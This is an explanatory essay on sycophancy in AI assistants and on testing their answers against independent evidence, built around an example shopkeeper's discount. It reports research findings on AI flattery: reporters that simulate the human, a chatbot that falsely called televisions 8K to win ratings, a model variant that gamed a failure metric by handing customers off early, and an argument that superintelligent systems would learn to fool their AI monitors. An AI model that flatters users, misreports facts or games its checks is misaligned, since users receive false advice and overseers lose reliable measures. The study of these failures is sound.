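Consistency checks may not distinguish a truthful system from one that tells users what they already believe. Someone with a coherent but false picture of a business can answer many questions about it without contradiction, and so can a system that imitates that person. Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help either. In an imaginary conversation in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe answers yes.

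Christiano and colleagues considered whether stricter checks could solve the problem. A bad reporter would then have to look consistent on every check a person could apply. They suspect some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Cheating might also take less computation than translating honestly, since it depends mostly on a model of the human, which could be far simpler than the predictor's model of the world. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check may still give honest reporters a large advantage.

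The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen showing the diamond might go up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report the diamond missing nine times and safe the tenth, while an honest reporter would report it missing all ten times. Penalising sudden changes would therefore seem to favour honesty.

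The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. Counterexamples like this show what could go wrong in the worst case and are not observations of how present assistants behave.

### A probe that found Alice's opinion

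Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". A probe, which is a small program that reads the activations, gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

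[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The other term discourages the probe from giving 50% to both. Training uses no correct answers. The hope was that few features of a model's activations other than its knowledge would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions Ana would answer yes to and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The bracket becomes h − h, which is zero, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also zero. A probe for Ana's opinions would score as well as a probe for the truth, and so would a probe that always gave the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues therefore used known answers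 to decide which of the probe's two outputs meant "true".

The proof shows only that such probes can exist. To test whether training produces them, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews, adding to each a randomly chosen statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Probes trained for consistency accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. When the prompt didn't mention Alice, they classified the reviews well.

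In a subtler experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt explained this with examples but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. A developer who tested such a probe only on other topics would conclude that it worked, just as someone might conclude that Ana's assistant worked after testing it on everything except discounts.

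Farquhar and colleagues point out that the film-review probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, and may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. Either way, the probes had found something other than the truth. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

One reply, from Burns in 2022, is that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a method meant to keep probes from picking up the wrong feature, since the most prominent one left after standard data preparation may not be knowledge.

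The simpler method of training the probe on correct answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. This avoids the problem by bringing in outside evidence, but it is harder to do when nobody knows the correct answers or when a system has information that people lack.

### Answers with and without memory

The assistant's general knowledge of prices and margins came from training that ended before Ana's first message, so her beliefs didn't cause it. A developer can use this by running the same request with and without her notes. The answer without notes doesn't depend on what Ana has said in the past, so comparing the two answers is partly an outside check.

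This comparison would probably expose much of the sycophancy that Bensal and colleagues measured, as well as the unrequested refunds in Shao and colleagues' cases, because the models in both studies did better without the memories.

A difference between the answers produced with and without memory shows that memory had an effect, but not which answer is better. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study held correct beliefs, Mem0's notes often led the model from a wrong answer to the right one. A system that always used the answer it produced without memory would lose those improvements and the benefit of all useful information about the user. It would do better to treat a difference as a reason to look for evidence about which answer to use.

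In February, for example, an assistant without notes might offer Ana several ways to raise profit and ask about her margin, while the same assistant with notes recommends a discount. That difference would be a good reason to ask for October's costs. But if Ana asked whether the October discount had raised profit, the assistant without notes couldn't tell her, because even if training had taught it how margins work in general, it wouldn't know what she paid for stock last autumn.

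The model's training is also not wholly independent of users like Ana. If many shopkeepers believe that discounts pay, that belief may be common in the text the model learned from and in the ratings later used to train it. Both answers could then be wrong in the same way, and a different model might share the error if it learned from similar text.

The comparison also assumes that the weights haven't changed since before the user arrived, but a model like Composer keeps training on user reactions. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, makes the related point that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single, unchanging base model. A developer could compare a model that keeps learning from users with an older copy, though the copy would gradually go out of date.

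### Changing only the user's view

Another test doesn't require an older copy. Suppose the assistant's prompt contains October's prices, sales and costs, along with Ana's opinion that the discount worked. A tester reverses the opinion in the prompt, keeps the figures the same and asks again. If the assistant calls the discount profitable when Ana likes it and unprofitable when she doesn't, the tester can tell that its answer follows her opinion, even without knowing the actual profit.

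The test directly checks that the answer does not depend on the user's belief once the facts are fixed, which is half of what makes evidence independent of the user. It works only if the tester changes nothing but the opinion. This is easy when a note says that Ana holds the view. If the note says only that the October discount paid off, the tester must first decide whether it records an opinion or a fact.

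Sometimes an answer should change with the user's view. If Ana says she dislikes running sales, an assistant has good reason to suggest something else. The test is for questions like whether profit rose, where her opinion of discounts doesn't change the right answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a training method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They record the model's answer to a plain question, add a sentence to the question in which the user favours a wrong option, and train the model to respond as it did to the plain version. This output training needs no answer key because the target is the model's own earlier answer.

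They also tried training the activations. Here h(p) stands for the model's activations on prompt p, and training reduces the average of

‖h_new(question with opinion) − h_old(plain question)‖²

over the model's layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share. The subscripts mean that the activations on the plain question come from the model before training and stay fixed. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B had suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into the model while it read the version with the opinion, it avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

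The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on a standard set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Before training | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

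Each method improved the four Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini, the strongest model and the least sycophantic to begin with, gained only 3.2 points from output training, and its gain from activation training was within the margin of error. Accuracy on the plain questions fell by at most 1.2 points with output training and 2.5 with activation training.

Using the model's own answers as training targets mattered. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the user's wrong answers less often than before training.

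In these tests, the question itself contained the user's opinion. A natural next step would be for a developer to add a false belief to an assistant's stored notes and train the model to answer as if it weren't there. But Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. That would be a particular problem for an assistant with stored notes, because many of them are meant to change its answers.

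### A wrong answer that never changes

Consistency training extends whatever the model already does on plain questions. Irpan and colleagues say that their methods assume the model behaves well on those questions, and that a model can be trained to be "consistently *unsafe*". In their jailbreak experiments, they kept only examples where the model had refused the plain request for dangerous information. To filter factual questions the same way, a developer would have to know which plain answers were right. Otherwise the model learns to defend its mistakes as firmly as its correct answers, even when the user is right.

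The table gives three imaginary assistants' answers to whether a discount raised profit.

| | Profit rose, Ana pleased | Profit rose, Ana doubtful | Profit fell, Ana pleased | Profit fell, Ana doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Always favours discounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If only Ana's view changes, the assistant that agrees with her changes its answer, so the check catches it. The assistant that always favours discounts gives the same answer both times, so it passes, as does the assistant that uses the accounts.

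Training on approval could produce an assistant that tells users what they generally want to hear. If most shopkeepers like to hear that their discounts worked, a model may learn to say so to all of them, whatever the individual shopkeeper thinks. A test that varied one user's opinion would not detect this, because the model's answer would stay the same.

To catch this assistant, a tester has to change the facts. The tester could invent several sets of accounts, keeping Ana's opinion the same but raising the cost of each unit until the discount loses money. The tester can then calculate the right answers, and an assistant that still calls the discount profitable has failed. Passing would show that an assistant can work out profit when given accounts, but in October Ana gave her assistant only the number of units sold.

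## Learning from outcomes instead of immediate reactions

Ana presses the thumbs-up based on what she expects the discount to do. When she later closes her books for October, she sees that profit fell. An assistant could instead wait for the accounts and learn from the discount's actual effect.

Users can also wait to rate advice until they see its results. In February the assistant suggests another discount, and Ana likes the idea at once. Suppose that in a slow month she would sell 80 units at €50 or 120 at €45, for a profit of €800 at full price or €600 with the discount. If she rates the suggestion as soon as she reads it, she is rating a forecast, much of which came from the assistant.

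### Why rating on the spot rewards high expectations

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise users' hopes. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

value in foresight = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

value in hindsight = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(w)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, and U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from acting in that world with that state of mind. In foresight, s comes from b(z), the user's own beliefs, which the assistant has just influenced. In hindsight, s comes from P(w), the predictions of a world model that is not given the conversation. The assistant's words still matter in hindsight, but only through what the user goes on to do.

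Suppose the assistant could give Ana either of two replies in February. In the first, it tells her that the last discount paid off and that another should raise her profit to €1,000. In the second, it tells her that at the discounted margin of €5 she would have to sell 160 units to earn the €800 she can expect at full price. If she rates the reply immediately, the first probably gets the better rating because the promised profit is higher. If she follows the advice and rates it after the month's accounts close, she will have made €600 with the first reply or €800 with the second.

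A model can earn a higher immediate rating by giving better advice or, often more easily, by making the same advice sound better. Liang and colleagues call the result "positive illusion", in which the model exaggerates the good points and leaves out the bad ones.

### Simulating the result

Real results take time, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer from bad advice in order to grade it. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate the result. Their main setting is an online shop, where training works like this:

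1. The chatbot sees a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The customer can't see the features and has a requirement, such as an 8K screen.
2. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about the products, then buys one or none.
3. The world model works out what happens next, for instance whether the product meets the requirement.
4. An evaluator who knows this result compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
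5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as it did in the preferred interaction.

Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, played the customer, the evaluator and the world. The chatbots were smaller models from the same family. For comparison, the team trained other copies on choices that the evaluator made without step 3.

Liang and colleagues also prove how much an evaluator can miss by looking only a limited distance ahead. Let each step's benefit lie between r_min and r_max, and let each step count γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. An evaluator who sees N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

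γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If monthly benefits lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. An evaluator who sees only the current month (N = 0) can be wrong by as much as 9. The error is at most about 2.5 for one who sees a year ahead, and about 0.2 for one who sees three years ahead. If people choose the better option more reliably when the difference is bigger, a long enough view makes their choices almost the same as those of someone who could see the whole future. The proof deals with how far ahead the evaluator sees and assumes that what the evaluator sees is true.

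### What happened to the shoppers

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

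| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After results simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the shop's three sets was 8K. This chatbot described two of them as 8K, while the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of them was.

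The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
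| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so an A/B test based only on those ratings would have given no reason to prefer either one. People's first ratings correlated with how much they benefited for the hindsight version, but not significantly for the other version. This fits the earlier finding that training on approval makes approval weaker evidence.

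The participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers told them the result directly. A real shopper might take weeks to notice that a television isn't 8K, or never notice. The training also had only a small effect on a general test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's preferences. The untrained model scored 0.685 (lower is better). Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training on simulated hindsight lowered it to 0.667.

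### What a simulated result can add

Simulated results contain no new information about the world, but they help because they remove the reward for persuasion. The world model's input doesn't include the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggeration can't improve the predicted result. The world model's mistakes may make training less accurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by persuading users to believe them. This is why even the chatbot's own model, which simulated results less accurately, was good enough to turn a loss into a benefit.

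Under the definition of independent evidence, a simulated result can be independent of the user's belief but not of the system. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that Ana's profit will rise whenever she runs a discount. Training will then reward the assistant for recommending discounts. The assistant no longer has to flatter her to get this reward, but its advice is still wrong, and the reward doesn't depend on her actual accounts.

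The shop experiment avoided this problem because a table of product features determined the result in each case. Ana's assistant has no comparable data unless someone supplies her costs. If the assistant has memory, developers would also have to keep Ana's stored opinions, as well as the conversation, out of the simulation, because a world model given the note "the October discount paid off" will probably repeat the mistake.

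Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For example, a discount might lead customers to wait for the next sale, which would not show up in February's figures.

### Lessons from recorded results

*Learning on the Job* tests an agent that works for a simulated bank. After each conversation, a program checks whether the customer's records in the bank's database are in the correct final state. The customer's opinion of the service doesn't affect the result. The agent started with an empty memory and attempted each of 97 tasks four times.

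One version of the agent received only a verdict of correct or incorrect. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Another version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With Mistral Large as the model, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Of the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, it solved five with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

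Ana's profit figure is a verdict of this kind. It shows that the discount cost her money, but not whether she should have chosen a smaller discount or none at all. Her margin is more useful because it shows how many extra units she would have to sell to make up for each possible discount.

The verdict-only agent had one advantage. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. This may be partly because it mostly solved tasks it could already manage without memory.

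Both versions could write to memory only after the task was over and the verdict had arrived. This rule was meant to keep confident mistakes from entering memory partway through a conversation. It would also have kept Ana's delight out of memory until her accounts were ready. But the bank's verdicts were always right, and the study doesn't show how well the method would handle late, missing or mistaken ones.

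### Testing a memory against events

Comparing an assistant's answers with and without memory doesn't by itself show which is better. To determine that, *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about future events, whose answers eventually become known.

Their agent keeps lessons from past forecasts. For each new question it makes one forecast with the relevant lessons and one without, and scores both once the event is over. The Brier score adds up the squared errors:

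BS = Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Here p_k is the probability the agent gave to outcome k, and y_k is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The system then adjusts the weight of each lesson it used:

new weight = old weight + (BS without lessons − BS with lessons)

The higher a lesson's weight, the more likely the system is to retrieve it again. Suppose the lessons move a forecast for a home win from 60% to 70%, and the home team wins. The score improves from 0.32 to 0.18, so each lesson gains 0.14.

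On 500 questions from the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, spread over ten weeks, the full system improved GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 0.19 to 0.14 (lower is better). When Zhang and colleagues kept the weight of every lesson fixed, the score was 0.17, so part of the gain came from learning which lessons to trust. One lesson that lost weight was to look up the content of a speech that had not happened yet.

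The benefit was much smaller for three other models, which improved by only 3.0–4.5% on the same questions. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the results for four models ranged from a 4.4% improvement to a 1.3% decline. A system can use true outcomes to reject bad lessons and may still have no useful ones.

### Finding out what went wrong in a complaint

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery business Keeta trained its own customer-service model to replace GPT-5.4. Most conversations with customers have no reference answer to check the model's responses against. A low rating can draw attention to a conversation, but it can't show that the model made a mistake.

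To establish that, an outside model examines the conversation, the order records, the agent's tool results and the company policy in force at the time. An independent reviewer then challenges the verdict. If the evidence is incomplete, the case counts as inconclusive and stays out of training. The process also samples some conversations that don't look suspicious, so it may catch mistakes that pleased the customer, such as the unrequested refunds that earned high ratings in Shao and colleagues' cases.

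A confirmed failure may come from a badly written policy, a broken tool or a mistake by the judge, which the company fixes separately. If the model is at fault, the system finds the model's first wrong decision and writes a corrected version, using only what the model could have known at that moment. For example, if a status tool returned only "not picked up" but the model told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the correction can remove that claim. It can't replace the claim with something the restaurant reported later, because that would train the model to state things it couldn't have known.

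The model then attempts the same decision again. A copy of the model, given the diagnosis and the correction, serves as the teacher, and training moves the model's own answer towards the teacher's. Before each new version replaces the previous one, it must do at least as well in tests and be compared with GPT-5.4 on real customers, and a person must approve it.

In the tests, a refund counts only if the simulated order system carried it out, whatever the model told the customer. Over five rounds of training, the share of the 559 test conversations that had a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The final version completed 94.1% of the test cases correctly, below GPT-5.4's 96.8%.

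After the first round, confirmed failures had fallen by about a third, but customer satisfaction had gone from 4.6 points behind GPT-5.4 to 8.0 points behind. By the last round, the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant. The early figures come from few ratings, so the wider gap may be noise, but a company that looked only at satisfaction might have abandoned the method after one round.

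CARE still relies heavily on judgement. The outside model makes the diagnoses, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often it identifies the right cause. They also have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones.

### Letting the user choose what to measure

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, calls for AI systems that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the environment instead of from people who judge an action before seeing its effects. Sutton also presents the paper in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

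In their proposal, the user sets a goal and the system turns it into things it can measure. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Training then works on two levels. On the lower level, the agent learns to improve the measurements. On the upper level, the system adjusts which measurements count, and by how much, based on the user's satisfaction. This way, a small amount of user feedback could direct a large amount of learning from the world.

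Silver and Sutton allow learning from what people say about their own experience. Someone who has eaten a cake can report a consequence of the recipe, such as whether the cake tasted good, while someone who approves the recipe beforehand is only predicting the result.

For Ana, the goal might be profit, which the system would read from her accounts. If she later complained that the extra orders were ruining her weekends, the upper level could start counting her working hours too. That is a sensible use of her feedback because she is the authority on what she wants from her shop.

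But the upper level can also reintroduce sycophancy. Ana is happiest in months when she sells a lot. If the system adjusts its measurements to match her satisfaction, it may gradually give more weight to units sold and less to profit, until it recommends discounts again. To avoid this, it would need some way to tell whether her goals have changed or she is mistaken about her results.

The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that systems need signals based on what actually happened, but argues that rewards are only one way to learn. People also learn from each other through language. A bookkeeper could explain margins to Ana's assistant in a minute, so Ana wouldn't have to lose money on another sale for it to learn.

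### Delay and chance

Ana waits a month for her accounts, but someone who asks for advice about a pension may wait thirty years for the result. One way to shorten the wait is to use an earlier sign of the result. Ana knows her margin on the first day of the sale, and can use it to work out how many units she needs to sell. Early signs work when people understand how they lead to the final result. Her daily takings are also an early sign, but they would have misled her.

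Good advice can also turn out badly. In the forecasting example, suppose the home team's true chance of winning was 70%, exactly as the lessons suggested. If it loses anyway, the forecast with lessons scores 0.98 and the one without scores 0.72, so the lessons lose 0.26 for being right. Averaged over wins and losses, they gain only

0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02

per question. The gain is positive, so good lessons should come out ahead in the end. But it would take well over 300 independent questions before the average gain was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A forecasting system may get that many in a few months. Ana gets twelve sets of monthly accounts a year.

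Pooling results from many shops would help if the shops are similar. A system can also learn more from each result by recording the details behind it. October's profit alone might be a fluke, but the fall in margin from €10 to €5 follows from the prices, so the system doesn't need a second month to confirm it.

### What the result is a result of

The example of Ana's discount assumed that she would have sold 100 units in October at the old price. Suppose instead that a rival had opened next door and she would have sold only 60. Her profit at €50 would have been €600, so the discount, which gave her a profit of €750, would have been a good decision. Her accounts would look the same in both cases.

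An outcome is therefore evidence about a decision only when compared with what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues can make this comparison easily because their agent can forecast the same match twice without affecting it. Ana can't repeat October, but she could discount half her products, or alternate weeks with and without the discount. Jiang and colleagues replay failed conversations where they can, changing the model, the policy or the tools one at a time. When they still can't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown.

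Even a clean comparison may not show which memory helped. Live-Evo retrieves up to five memories for a question and changes all their weights by the same amount, so a useless memory can gain weight along with a useful one. Their weights can diverge only when later questions use them in different combinations.

### Advice that nobody follows, and results that nobody reports

If Ana ignores a warning about her margin and runs the sale, the accounts show what the sale did but not what would have happened if she had heeded it. If she cancels the sale, nobody finds out how it would have gone. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing similarly received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a good television would not have learned of the mistake.

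Forecasts partly address this problem. The assistant could tell Ana to expect a profit of about €600 with the discount and €800 without it. Whichever she chooses, she can later check that forecast against her accounts. But she can't check the other one, so an assistant that is wrong only about the options people reject could stay wrong for a long time.

Delayed feedback can also fail to capture results when the user is the only person who reports them. If the assistant asks in March how the February sale went, Ana may answer that it went brilliantly, but she may have looked only at the takings again. Her answer would still be a reaction, even though it came later. Waiting helps only if she or the assistant learns the facts. In the shop study, the researchers ensured this by telling buyers whether the product was suitable. The bank's database and Keeta's order records avoid the problem because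 they don't depend on anyone's account of events. Where no such record exists, the next best option is to ask Ana for particular figures.

### When the measure becomes the target

A system rewarded for a measurement may learn to improve the measurement without improving what it stands for. Suppose Ana's assistant is rewarded for each month's reported profit. It could advise her to record a supplier's October invoice in November, which would raise October's reported profit without making her any richer.

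Jiang and colleagues ran into this when they trained a version of their model with a different method, which taught it to prefer corrected decisions to faulty ones. Its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, slightly lower than the deployed version's, because it passed customers to a human in the first turn and so had few chances to make a mistake. The other test revealed the problem, because the model completed only 15.1% of cases correctly.

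A second measure helps when the same trick can't improve both. For Ana, the second measure alongside monthly profit could be cash in the bank, or profit over a whole year, which wouldn't change when most invoices are moved between months. Jiang and colleagues also keep the conversations used for training separate from the test cases and require a person to approve each release. These safeguards don't rule out a trick that improves every measure.

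Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher at Astera, sees a deeper danger in the need for ground truth itself. He makes his argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) and the discussion below it, which are about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. A system that keeps learning beyond what humans already know must decide which new ideas to keep. If it keeps whatever seems right, its errors will compound, so it needs some ground truth to select by. Byrnes says that this "basically amounts to an objective function", a quantity the system learns to maximise. He argues that with enough learning of this kind, the decent behaviour the system picked up from human writing fades and it pursues the objective by any means that work, so that a rule against lying, for example, becomes a rule against getting caught.

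Byrnes is writing about learning on the scale of whole new sciences, and doubts that language models can do this at all. Byrnes is moderately optimistic that the effects of training in good character will last in language-model systems of roughly human ability. The argument therefore gives little reason to fear an assistant that corrects its notes about Ana's shop.

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggest repeating character training as the system learns, or mixing in rewards from equally capable AIs that look for deception. Byrnes replies that character training weakens as the model changes, because it depends on patterns the model learned from human text, such as that people who promise to be honest usually are. He also argues that if the AIs judging the system stay fixed while it keeps improving, it will eventually learn to fool them. No experiment has settled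 this dispute, because the kind of system it concerns doesn't exist.

The commenter who suggested repeating the character training also notes that people learn a great deal simply from being surprised, which doesn't look like pursuing a goal. Byrnes agrees that failed predictions can correct beliefs, but says this doesn't determine what a system will try to achieve. Outcomes could therefore be used only to correct a system's beliefs. Ana's assistant can replace "the October discount paid off" with "the October discount cut profit from €1,000 to €750" without being rewarded when her profit rises. It would then have the right figures for February and no reason to move her invoices.

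## Checking claims against documents, tools and other models

Ana doesn't have to run another sale to learn something about it. A calculator gives February's break-even point at once: with the 10% discount, she has to sell 160 units instead of the 80 she expects to sell at full price. In general, a shop that cuts a price by d when its margin is m has to sell

m / (m − d)

times as many units to earn the same profit. With Ana's €10 margin, a discount of €2 would need only 25% more sales, or 100 units.

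A calculator can't predict whether Ana will sell 160 units, because that depends on how customers respond to the price. Her only evidence is from October, when the same discount raised sales by half. But the arithmetic turns a vague belief that discounts are profitable into a specific claim about demand, and October's figures make that claim look doubtful.

### Three questions about a stored claim

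Suppose Ana mentions an article in a trade magazine, and the assistant stores a note that a 10% discount raises a small shop's profit. Before relying on the note, a system could check three things.

| Question | Compare the note with | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ana say it? | The conversation | Ana may have misread the article |
| Does the source support it? | The article | The article may be mistaken |
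| Is the source right? | Sales records from similar shops | The records may contain errors |

These questions are easy to confuse. A write gate that checks notes against the chat addresses only the first. An accurate citation goes further by showing that a source supports the claim, but the source could still be wrong, or right only for shops with bigger margins than Ana's.

### Claims that a program can check

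A system can check a computable claim by running a calculation or database query and comparing the result with the claim. To check the claim that October's discount raised profit, it would look up the prices, costs and units sold in Ana's accounts and work out the profit for both months. It can check code by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. If an agent reports it has booked a ticket, a query to the booking database will show whether the ticket exists. Such a query would have exposed the invented bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

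The user's opinion can affect the inputs to a calculation and the choice of what to calculate, though it can't change the result once those are set. If Ana types in a unit cost of €35 instead of €40, the break-even point for February falls from 160 units to 120, exactly the number she would sell at the discounted price. The arithmetic is correct, but the sale looks harmless when it would cost her €200. And if the system takes "the discount worked" to mean that sales rose, its program will confirm the note.

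A model also needs to distinguish a tool's result from a person's report of it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had answered correctly, and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models were particularly likely to adopt the wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it. Most of them were nearly as likely to adopt it when a user said the tool had returned it. A memory system should therefore record whether a profit figure came from Ana's accounting software or from her description of what the software showed.

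### Testing a lesson by replaying a decision

Agents also store lessons about how to act, and these are harder to look up in a database. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, propose "locally verified memory", which tests each lesson at the decision it came from. Their system, Anchor, works like this:

1. After a task, the model looks back over what it did and picks up to five decisions that mattered. It labels each one a success or a failure and writes a lesson from it.
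2. The system returns to the saved situation and calculates how likely the model is to take each available action, with the lesson in the prompt and without it.
3. It discards the lesson if the probabilities hardly change.
4. It also discards the lesson if the change goes the wrong way. A lesson from a success must make the original action more likely and leave it as the model's top choice. A lesson from a failure must make that action less likely or put another one first.

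One test used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons barely changed the model's choices. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B succeeded at 402 new tasks.

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Every lesson kept | 73.4% |
| Only lessons with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Only lessons with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |
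| Best of ten other methods | 92.5% |

Almost all the benefit of filtering came from checking the direction. Anchor also stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept everything.

Anchor checks how a lesson affects the model but doesn't check whether the lesson is true. The model itself assigns the labels "success" and "failure" after reviewing the task and the feedback on it. In the simulated household, the environment provides that feedback. If the feedback were Ana's thumbs-up instead, the model would probably label its October congratulations a success, and a lesson to praise her discounts could then pass both tests.

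### When the evidence contradicts the user

A system can check a claim against documents by searching for relevant passages and having a model judge whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. This can reduce sycophancy only if the model follows the passages when the user disagrees with them.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this on 709 difficult research questions with four open-weight models. They collected wrong answers that each model had given without any evidence. They then asked the questions again, with a user who was certain of the wrong answer and wanted the model to confirm it. The prompt also contained passages on the topic, which included the correct answer in only one of two conditions.

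| Model | Gain in accuracy from passages with the answer, when the user insisted | Loss of accuracy from the user's insistence, with those passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 90.2 points | 3.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 points | 12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 40.4 points | 32.9 points |

Passages containing the answer raised accuracy by 75.1 points across all four models, but Nemotron still gave the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time with the correct one in its prompt. Similarly, in Xiang and colleagues' conflict task, a model often followed the user's preference despite having the evidence against it. By contrast, gpt-oss adopted the user's answer in only 4.7% of cases, but the user's insistence raised the share in which it declined to answer from 0.4% to 8.3%. Some of those refusals may be a reasonable response to a request to confirm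 something false.

Models can also side with an outside source for poor reasons. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer. When models changed their answer, they usually switched to the one backed by whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer. The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy reflects a general tendency to give claims in the prompt too much weight, more than an attempt to win approval.

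If the following results are right, making a model resist its users may also make it resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the models had got wrong. Prompts warning against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or reliable sources.

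A developer can train a model separately to resist pressure and to respond to the evidence supplied. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) uses different reward terms for the two. This reduced sycophancy in five models on every measure in the study.

### How the user's belief gets into the search

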